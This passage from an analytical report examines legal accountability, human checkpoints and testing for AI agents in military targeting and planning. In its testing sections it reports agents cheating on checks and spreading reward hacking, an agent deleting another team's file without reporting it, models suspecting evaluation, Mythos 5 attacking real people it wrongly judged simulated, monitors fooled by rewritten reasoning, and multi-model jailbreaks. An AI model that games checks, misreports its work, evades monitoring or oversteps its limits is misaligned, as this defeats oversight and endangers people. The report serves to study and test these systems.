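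A single agent acting as the filter can carry one bad assumption through every step. Among human staff, different people tend to make different mistakes, so a collection manager who doubts the sawmill may catch an analyst's error. The agent's memory may also lead it to treat two similar nights differently, which makes its habits harder to learn than a colleague's. Human staff work is also slow, and Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Losing the Loop* that this kind of friction used to force people to pause and reflect.

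Davidovic's standard for human judgement is also loose. In some places, human judgement only has to be part of the explanation of a strike, while in others it has to be among the "primary determinants". The commander in the launcher example meets the weaker standard because they prioritised launchers and approved the rockets. They fail the stricter one, but so would many commanders who rely on human staffs.

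The argument is therefore strong against an agent that sifts hundreds of feeds with nobody checking, but weaker against the launcher agent, which made about five important choices, few enough for a small staff to review if the agent displayed them. Braga and colleagues would require each recommendation to come with a justification that people can trace to the data sources consulted. In the launcher example, this would have shown the commander that three reports conflicted, but not that the agent's map was missing a road tunnel.

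### The duty to take precautions

Suppose the vehicle at the sawmill was a timber lorry and the rockets killed three loggers. Suppose also that the agent had access to an archive showing that crews worked there at night, but never searched it.

An honest and reasonable mistake does not break the law of war, so lawyers would look closely at the precautions. The main text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which Queguiner uses as the primary source for a list of them. The article requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

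The article covers planners as well as the commander. The law of war places obligations only on people, so an agent that replaces the planners does not take on their share of the duty. That share presumably falls on the commander, the remaining staff and perhaps whoever set up the agent.

Lawyers could disagree about what was feasible at the sawmill. Algeria's declaration on joining the protocol, as reproduced by WIPO, interprets "feasible" in light of "the information and means available at the time". The force had the record of night work, but it was not on the commander's screen. Staff could also have watched for ten more minutes, although the agent had not offered that option. The short deadline would count in the commander's favour, but it was the agent's estimate.

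*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* finds that legal debate has focused on the human operator's time, knowledge and biases. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify must also cover the accuracy and reliability of the AI system. This seems right, and it would mean that part of the breach happened weeks earlier, when someone accepted the 20 per cent assumption without asking about timber crews.

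Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) explains that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander at the sawmill acted in good faith on a plausible proposal and would probably not be guilty of a crime. Repeated errors could change that. JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* suggests that deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply a form of indirect intent to target civilians.

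### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. It does not cover a commander's own decision to attack, so at the sawmill it would concern the commander's superiors. According to ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a prosecutor has to show that:

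- the accused had authority over the subordinate
- the accused knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit a crime
- the accused could have acted but failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it

The wording of the knowledge test varies:

| Source | The superior is liable if they knew, or... |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a crime was under way or coming |
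| Tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda | "had reason to know" |
| International Criminal Court, military commanders | "should have known", given the circumstances at the time |
| International Criminal Court, civilian superiors | "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crime |

None of these tests imposes strict liability, because superiors only have to take steps within their power. But superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can still be liable. If the agent's logs showed that it had mistaken lorries for launchers four times in a month, and the commander's superior never read them, "should have known" would be the easiest test to meet. Unread logs might also count as information the superior had.

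The case would still probably fail, because no subordinate committed a crime. The commander made an honest mistake, and the agent is not a subordinate in law. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) explains why for autonomous weapons, and the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that only makes proposals. Command responsibility concerns a relationship between people and requires a complete crime, including the guilty state of mind, which a machine cannot have. A superior must also punish offenders or report them for prosecution, and neither is possible with software.

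Other scholars reply that a superior can be liable even when the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, so a machine's harmful act should be enough to make the superior liable. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptions, whereas no machine can ever form intent.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to ensure that these systems were properly designed and tested, and step in to prevent violations. The people behind the system would bear any punishment. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as a kind of commander, and apply the "should have known" test.

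Their approach has the advantage that it could make the superior who ignored the logs liable, but it stretches the doctrine a long way. Superiors are liable because they have effective control over their forces, and a programmer has no power to stop a rocket battery. Spadaro's reading seems the better account of current law. A commentary in War on the Rocks also describes agents as subordinates. That may be a useful way to think about giving them orders, but it does not give them a subordinate's legal status.

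Superiors remain liable for crimes by subordinates who use agents. If a commander approved the strike knowing that the men were loggers, a superior who knew of the plan and could have stopped it might be guilty too.

### The responsibility of the state

The state's responsibility is easier to establish because it does not generally depend on anyone's criminal intent. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army, counts as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with cyber operations, concludes that it does not matter who or what carried out the action. If the strike on the sawmill broke the duty to take precautions, the state could not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

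The state would then owe reparation in principle, but the loggers' families might have no court that could hear their claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", which would hold states rather than individuals responsible. Such a system would probably help the families more than a prosecution of the commander that might fail.

### The responsibility gap

Critics of military AI have long warned of a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody is properly to blame. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) credits the idea to Andreas Matthias in 2004 and applies it to decision-support systems, where people and software share the work in ways that obscure who is responsible. The best-known argument about weapons comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could reasonably be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a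 war crime, and that such weapons should therefore be illegal.

Schieman replies in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killing by such weapons. This is fairly persuasive for the launcher agent, because people chose its tools, accepted its assumptions and approved its proposal. Each of them bears some of the blame, though perhaps only a small share.

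The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gives what may be the best reply on criminal law. He points out that soldiers who attack a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it is a tank, are not criminals either. The gap in criminal responsibility therefore matters only if machines make it larger, and Heller expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that an accountability gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. In human targeting, the specialist can blame the commander's pressure for a low casualty estimate, and the commander can blame the intelligence. AI adds more people and steps. Human and machine errors also cause each other, so Bo doubts that anyone can compare their error rates cleanly. Bo had found no prosecutions over AI-enabled targeting by 2025,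 so there is no case law to show how courts would divide the blame.

Heller is probably right that the gap is not new, but Bo is right that this is a poor reason to widen it. States in the UN weapons talks have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts, but that principle does not settle which person is accountable. Doctrine could do so by naming the officer who must check an agent's main assumptions and the officer who may authorize it to move sensors.

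### The moral crumple zone

There is also a risk that blame falls on the wrong person, the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo quotes Elish's finding that pilots remained responsible for the flight as automation took over more control of aircraft.

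The watch officer in the launcher example could have cancelled the drone's move but did not know about the brigade's crossing, and is an obvious candidate for blame. The commander's position is only somewhat better. An Australian officer writing for The Cove has a similar worry about commanders who answer for recommendations they cannot fully audit.

Armed forces concentrate responsibility in commanders on purpose. A ship's captain can be held responsible for a grounding that happened while the captain was asleep, which gives captains a strong reason to train the watch. A commander who will be held responsible for an agent's actions has a similar reason to test the agent, limit its tools and reject its proposals when they are hard to understand.

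This reply works for a commander who had a real choice about using the agent. It is less convincing when headquarters measures units by how much they use AI, as under the January strategy, and it barely applies to the watch officer. Lawfare focuses more on the institution, arguing that the US military has the tools to use AI responsibly but needs the commitment to do so. An inquiry into the sawmill strike should therefore include the people who approved the agent's permissions.

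### Checkpoints, logs and adjustable autonomy

Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University offer the most developed proposal for preserving human judgement. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), would require human approval at defined "escalation thresholds", outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that they can audit. Commanders would adjust an agent's autonomy to the mission and risk. High-risk work would need more human involvement, while urgent work could be given more autonomy, with safeguards.

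Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override an output, either when the decision is made or earlier through design. They set out five levels of autonomy, from software that only assists to systems that direct themselves, and describe the human role at each. The launcher agent is "advisory" when it ranks options and closer to "supervisory" when it moves the drone, so a force would have to rate each function separately.

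Annett and Giordano also overstate current US policy when they write that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in every operational engagement of AI-based systems. The directive does not require this even for all weapons, and it does not cover standalone agents.

The proposal partly answers the worry about a responsibility gap, because a log would show investigators who approved what and on which evidence. But *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns that "traceability is not accountability". Reconstructing how a system reached an output does not establish who should answer for it. The logs would help most if doctrine had already assigned each decision to someone.

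Whether checkpoints answer Davidovic's argument depends on where they are. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes an earlier version of the model, which would give more latitude to systems that combine intelligence and classify sensor data, but require immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. Davidovic's argument is that the important choices happen while the agent combines the intelligence. A checkpoint at target designation would have caught little at the sawmill, where the commander already had to approve the strike.

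Checkpoints could also make the crumple zone worse. Each one requires another signature, and whoever signs takes on blame even if they had no time to check anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum review time, with waivers for operational commanders and exclusions for urgent defensive systems, because an operator who doesn't have at least a few seconds can end up rubber-stamping decisions. A few seconds would not be enough to read the launcher agent's proposal.

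Earlier checkpoints would help more. The agent could be required to stop before taking a sensor from another unit, setting aside a report that contradicts its conclusion, or dropping an option from the list. At the sawmill, an analyst would have seen the informant's report while there was still time to make a phone call. Three two-minute stops would have delayed the rockets from 03:02 to 03:08, still before 03:10, when the agent predicted the launcher would leave.

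## What testing can show about an agent's readiness

Checkpoints slow work down, so a force will want to put them where the agent is most likely to be wrong. Test and evaluation, the disciplined collection and assessment of evidence about how a system behaves, should identify those places. When the Pentagon launched Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, doubt that published test methods can support such a promise for AI agents. Their review, written for an AI governance research group at Arcadia Impact, covers the problem in unusual detail.

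### Readiness levels and operational tests

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA devised and the Pentagon later adopted.

| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The basic principles hold, and experiments support the idea for using them |
| 4 and 5 | The main components work together, first in a laboratory and then in more realistic conditions |
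| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a detailed simulation |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment, such as a field exercise |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on real missions |

The scale helps managers judge whether a technology is mature enough to build a programme around. It does not measure how often the system fails, how much harm a failure does or whether an ordinary staff can use it. A level also applies only to a particular job in a particular setting. After months of operations, the launcher agent could be at level 9 for summarising intelligence reports but only level 5 for identifying vehicles in a forest. An official who heard only that the agent was "at level 9" would badly overestimate its readiness to identify vehicles. The level also does not carry over when a new model replaces the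 old one.

Operational testing gives better evidence of readiness than developmental testing. Developmental tests, which the builder and the programme office usually run, check whether a system meets its specification. Operational tests check whether typical users can carry out their mission with the system and keep it running in realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. For the launcher agent, this could mean two weeks of night exercises with decoys, jammed radios and an out-of-date map. This might well reveal the missing tunnel. But two weeks would cover only a tiny share of the situations the agent will meet, so someone has to argue that the results hold for the rest.

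### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out that argument. It consists of a claim that a system is acceptable for some use, the evidence for the claim, and the reasoning that joins the two. For the launcher agent, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the agent can tell launchers from other heavy vehicles well enough to choose where a drone looks next.
- **Evidence:** in 300 night runs on a training range, it was right 92 per cent of the time.
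- **Argument:** the range resembles the places where the force will use the agent.

The evidence could be sound and the claim still false, because a training range lacks some of the conditions found in the field, such as timber lorries driving around at night. Richard and colleagues consider the argument connecting the evidence to the claim the weak point for agents. A test programme can meet every procedural requirement and still give little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

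They also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field an agent. Testing produces data, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. The official who decides whether to field the agent weighs the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule. A force under daily missile attack might reasonably accept an agent that is wrong 8 per cent of the time, but it should at least know that error rate and the conditions in which it applies.

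### The review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 practices, counting one only if the document described what testers examine, at what stage and against which criterion. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if a method description stated or directly implied it. They used about a dozen expert interviews to help interpret the results.

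Eight assumptions remained, in four groups.

| Group | What testers usually assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | It builds new sequences of actions, so two similar tasks can end very differently |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources, and a retrieved document may contain hostile instructions |
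| Specifiability | They know which systems it connects to | It may gain tools and subagents after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step depends on the one before, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
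| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its goals as the situation changes |
| Composability | A component behaves much the same inside a larger system | Agents pass each other free text that no tester has seen |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the authority and time to step in | Speed, opacity and delegation reduce both understanding and time |

The review identifies the problem of supervision but mostly leaves remedies aside, since they would require experiments with human operators.

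Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from documents, without testing an agent. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts, and classified programmes may already have better methods. The review is therefore good evidence of a gap in published practice but weak evidence about any particular system.

Most of these assumptions don't hold for human staff officers either. Officers learn, forget and reorder priorities, and no one can list in advance everything they might do. Forces still certify them through courses, exercises and supervised duty, which is roughly what Nichols suggests for agents. The comparison is limited because a hundred copies of one model will probably share the same blind spot. Richard and colleagues suggest buying from several suppliers for this reason.

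### Three examples from headquarters

The review applies its findings to invented command scenarios. In one, an agent tracks units across a theatre and proposes new assignments. It suggests moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also suggests moving the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attacking force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

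Testers commonly group cases that they expect an agent to handle alike and try one from each group. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might group them together, try only the one involving the maintenance unit, and pass the agent. Narrower groups would help only if the tester had already thought of screening forces. The launcher agent poses the same difficulty, because "redirect a drone" covers both a harmless move and one that leaves a brigade unwatched during a river crossing.

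In another scenario, an agent in a naval task group combines radar, aircraft and sonar reports into a shared picture, which each watch inherits from the last. The agent also passes on its own inferences without marking them, so the relieving officer cannot tell which ships a sensor detected and which the agent only inferred. These stored inferences affect what the agent does next, but they did not exist when testers examined it. Current practice does not call for a new test because the software has not changed. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the old results valid, but the navy would lose the continuity between watches that it wanted the agent for.

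In the review's planning scenario, one agent divides a campaign problem among three subagents, which handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. The fault appears only when the coordinating agent combines the plans. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the agents have replaced those conversations.

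Forces should test the whole assembly of agents together, but each added agent multiplies the combinations to test. Richard and colleagues also cite research in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Tests on that scale cannot distinguish a better design from chance.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, that a task takes 50 steps, and that a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run is

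0.99^50 ≈ 0.605.

Nearly two runs in five would fail, even though the agent would score 99 per cent on a test of single steps. The next table shows how quickly the failure rate rises as the task gets longer.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 82% |

To finish 95 per cent of 50-step tasks without a mistake, the agent could afford only about one error in every thousand steps.

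"Independent" means that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. For agents this is doubtful, and the true figure could be higher or lower than 61 per cent. An agent might, for example, get half its steps wrong on the 2 per cent of missions where the map is out of date, and none wrong on the rest. Its average error rate would still be 1 per cent per step, but about 98 per cent of its runs would be flawless. The failures would be much worse, with around 25 wrong steps in each, and would occur at every headquarters that uses the same map.

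Errors can also build on each other. Richard and colleagues cite studies of long tasks in which agents failed more from accumulated small mistakes than from one bad answer. If the error rate per step is 1 per cent for the first 25 steps and 3 per cent for the next 25, the chance of a flawless run falls to about 36 per cent. A tester who had tried only short tasks would have predicted 61 per cent. But agents sometimes notice and correct a mistake. If the drone had found the sawmill empty, the launcher agent could have sent it on to the quarry. Multiplying single-step success rates gives too pessimistic an estimate in such cases, so testers need to run tasks at full length.

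Trials can also depend on each other. If an agent completes 100 independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Suppose instead that the 100 runs are five scenarios repeated 20 times each, and that outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides 100 by 1 + 19 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 9.5 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 27 per cent, although the summary would still be "100 runs, no failures".

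Agents that work together can copy each other's faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, on agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Catching the cheat gave limited protection, since 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. If one agent in a targeting cell recorded a damage estimate that it had never run, others might do the same, and tests of each agent alone would probably miss this.

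### Claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that the record might support as methods mature, four of which matter most for tasking.

Under a bounded mission, the force trusts the agent only in a stated role and under stated conditions. Makers of automated cars already list the roads, speeds and weather they designed a car for, and testers sample test conditions from that list. War is harder to describe in advance than traffic, and an enemy will try to push the agent outside its limits.

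Testers can check the steps an agent took as well as its answer. The launcher agent might propose a lawful strike without having checked the no-strike list, and testers who graded only the proposal would miss this. They can catch it by checking the log for the required steps in the required order, whatever words the agent used. Another AI model can read the logs faster than people can, but such judges are not yet reliable enough to certify anything. In one experiment that the review cites, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, and the judges' false positive rate rose by as much as 90 per cent.

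An executable limit is a rule enforced by ordinary code, which blocks any action that breaks it. Davidovic favours technical controls of this kind. Testers can examine such a rule without predicting everything the agent might try. An instruction like "follow the commander's intent" is too vague to turn into code, so testers cannot examine it this way.

To measure how much an agent's results vary between runs, testers repeat one task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. If the agent recommended rockets in 150 of 200 runs of the sawmill night and waiting in the other 50, the commander would know that the recommendation was a fairly close call. Testers could later use this measurement to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation.

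The remaining claims concern tracing a change to its cause, withdrawing false information from every place it has reached, and understanding how agents behave together. The last needs separate tests because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

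Many of the proposed methods come from early research papers, and nobody has validated them in a working headquarters. Executable limits look the most dependable, because they depend least on people predicting what the agent will do.

### Who writes down the mission

Testers cannot discover a bounded mission by examining the software. The force that will use the agent has to write it down. For the launcher agent, a first version might read:

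- It searches for time-sensitive launchers and proposes options, and it cannot send a firing order.
- It works only in areas where the map is less than 30 days old.
- It may redirect a drone that is supporting a unit only if that unit agrees.
- When sources conflict, an analyst decides which to believe.
- Every list of options includes waiting.

Most of these lines determine who decides what, which is a matter of doctrine. If the force hasn't settled them, the test team has to guess, and in effect it writes doctrine without the authority to do so. Richard and colleagues use the screening unit to make the same point. Testers cannot judge the agent's proposal to move the unit until someone has defined which reassignments the agent is authorized to propose.

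Doctrine writers depend on testers just as much. The 30-day limit on maps is a guess until somebody measures how fast the agent's performance declines as maps age. If tests showed that the agent coped well with year-old maps, the limit would needlessly stop staffs from using it. The limit would be dangerous if the agent failed with maps more than a week old, because staffs could keep using it for about three weeks after that point.

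So procedures have to be written and tested in rounds. A few pages of provisional procedure are enough for a first test, and each later test uses a version corrected in light of the previous results.

### How current models behave in tests

Recent results on commercial models help show why a force must test the particular model it intends to use. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios span 11 software environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,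 ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The two Gemini 4 models appeared in the tracker within a week of each other, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. A force that switched between them could not assume its old test results still applied.

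One of Gray Swan's examples resembles the case of the brigade's drone. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Cheating can also make an agent look more ready than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model may appear to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

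Models may also suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If an agent consulted other units during exercises because it suspected a test, but stopped consulting them on operations, testers could wrongly judge it ready.

The 96 per cent figure does not show that this happens, because a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's audit linked such awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts. But cheema finds that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

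An agent that mistakes a real situation for a test may be more dangerous for a military user than one that makes the opposite mistake. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that, in a recreation of the situation, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It reports similar results for models from other companies. Armed forces rehearse and fight on the same systems, so an agent could conceivably mistake a real operation for an exercise.

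None of these tests measures performance in a military role. Gray Swan tested ordinary tasks, and a low rate of cheating on them does not show that a model can weigh an informant's report against a satellite image. The 96 per cent figure comes from a safety test of a model before release. A fielded agent would also have memory, military tools, coded limits and a human staff working with it, any of which could make its behaviour better or worse. A force could learn more by running the agent on recorded inputs from real operations and comparing its choices with the ones it made in exercises.

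### Approval with an expiry date

An official can normally approve a truck once and rely on that decision for years, but an agent's memory, tools and underlying model may all change within weeks, and some faults will appear only in service. Richard and colleagues therefore treat approval to field an agent as a continuing decision. Where testers cannot produce evidence, the force should set conditions under which the approval lapses and name someone responsible for each condition.

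For the launcher agent, the conditions might look like this. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Approval lapses when | Owner |
|---|---|
| The map is more than 30 days old | Senior intelligence officer |
| The supplier replaces the model | Programme manager |
| The agent gains a new tool or subagent | Operations officer |
| Its choices drift outside the variation that testers measured | Test agency |
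| 90 days have passed since the last full review | Officer who approved fielding |

The owners need a way to notice these events. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as testers certified it, periodically running both versions on a sample of live inputs, and comparing the results. The copy is frozen because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline. They also borrow from US regulation of medical devices, under which a maker can get advance approval for a limited range of later changes. A force could likewise approve routine updates in advance and fully retest the agent only after larger ones.

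Monitoring an agent in service may become a less reliable way to make up for thin testing before fielding. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest, and Richard and colleagues list this as a primary unsolved problem. If owners set the threshold too low, the approval will lapse constantly and staffs will learn to ignore it. If they set the threshold too high, the approval will lapse only after an accident.

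Expiry also has a drawback in war, because an approval could lapse in the middle of a campaign. The sensible response is to reduce the agent's authority instead of switching it off. The launcher agent could go on searching reports and drafting proposals while a collection manager took back control of the drones. Staff would have to practise the change beforehand, and enough collection managers would have to be on duty to make it possible.

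The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models leaves little time for testing. If a force adopted every major release, the condition on replacing the model could end the approval every few months or more often. Testers would need a standard set of full-length tasks that they could rerun within days, and an owner with authority to keep the old model in service until they had finished.

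## What experiments show about machine plans and human checking

Even a thorough test of an agent leaves out the people who will check its work. If a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers catch a share d of its errors, the share of cases in which a mistake gets past them is

e(1 − d).

If a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors, a mistake gets through in 2 per cent of cases. Since 2025, researchers have published several estimates of the error rate (e) for military planning. They have published very little on the share of errors that reviewers catch (d), although most rules on human oversight depend on reviewers' detection rate.

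### COA-GPT and the DASH experiments

*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes an early research system from the US Army's research laboratory. Goecks put extracts from military doctrine into a language model's prompt, along with the mission in text and images. The model returned courses of action within seconds and revised them in response to a commander's comments. Goecks compared it with an expert human and with software that learns by trial and error, using a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II. A game is an easy way to test whether a plan works at all, but its rules are much simpler than those of a war. Doctrine also shapes the plans unusually directly in this design, so if the extracts in the prompt are out of date, the plans probably will be too.

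In April 2025 the US Air Force began testing similar tools with working battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a mission. The series of experiments is called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first, in Las Vegas, where operators and software developers spent two weeks building prototypes together. The Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people make.

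In the second experiment, six company teams and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. The organisers estimated that a single fix to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

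Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave a less enthusiastic account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans. The tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but some would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. Claude expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

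The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with the press release's enthusiasm, but the two accounts are compatible because human crews also produce unworkable plans. DefenseScoop quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, as saying that the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error".

A planning tool with the same error rate as a human crew can still create far more checking work because it produces more options. If a crew produces 200 options in an hour, a tool produces 6,000, and 30 per cent of each are unworkable, the crew's list contains 60 unworkable options and the tool's contains 1,800. Nobody will read 6,000 options in an hour, so the software has to rank them first, and the commander sees only those it ranks highly. Doctrine would need to specify who sets the ranking criteria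 and how many options the staff put forward.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven development teams. They worked on problems that included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to identified targets | Build whole courses of action |
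| Speed of people alone | Three plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Speed of the tools | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Under one minute |
| Usable share, people alone | Similar to the tools | 48% |
| Usable share, tools | About 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

Henley's figures for the third experiment, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compare the best of several tools with the typical performance of the human operators, which makes the software look better by comparison. Ohlund added other caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.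 Everyone received about 20 pages to read beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure, while the best software did not.

The company behind the tool with the 97 per cent result had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use, so the figure reflects both the tool and its developers' preparation. In a war the data would change every hour, and someone on the staff would have to keep preparing them.

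Weather is another reason for caution. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The tools probably had fewer chances to make the kind of mistake Claude described after the second experiment.

The result is still impressive, because people coped badly with unfamiliar problems, too much to read and too little time, all of which are common in war. But Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating options is only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists between a problem and an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Doctrine could reasonably let staffs use such tools for first drafts well before it lets the tools issue orders.

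The Air Force has since begun combining the tools. In June 2026, it brought in Space Force personnel to test a combination of tools from earlier sprints (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). A Space Force officer led a mixed crew in the latest DASH, in September. The organisers found that air and space operators face much the same decision problems, and workload data supported this (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). That is an argument for writing joint procedures for these tools instead of a separate set for each service. The 2025 sprints remain the best public evidence on how good the plans are.

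### Language models as judges of staff designs

If software can draft plans in seconds, a force may want to reorganise the staff around it. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, compared three designs:

- **Networked:** each traditional staff section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a few people and gets its own agent.
- **Relational:** several clusters of agents each write a complete plan, and a commander or senior officer chooses between them.
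- **Adaptive:** a small staff works with a planning agent, other agents test and adjust its plans, and the results feed back continuously to the staff.

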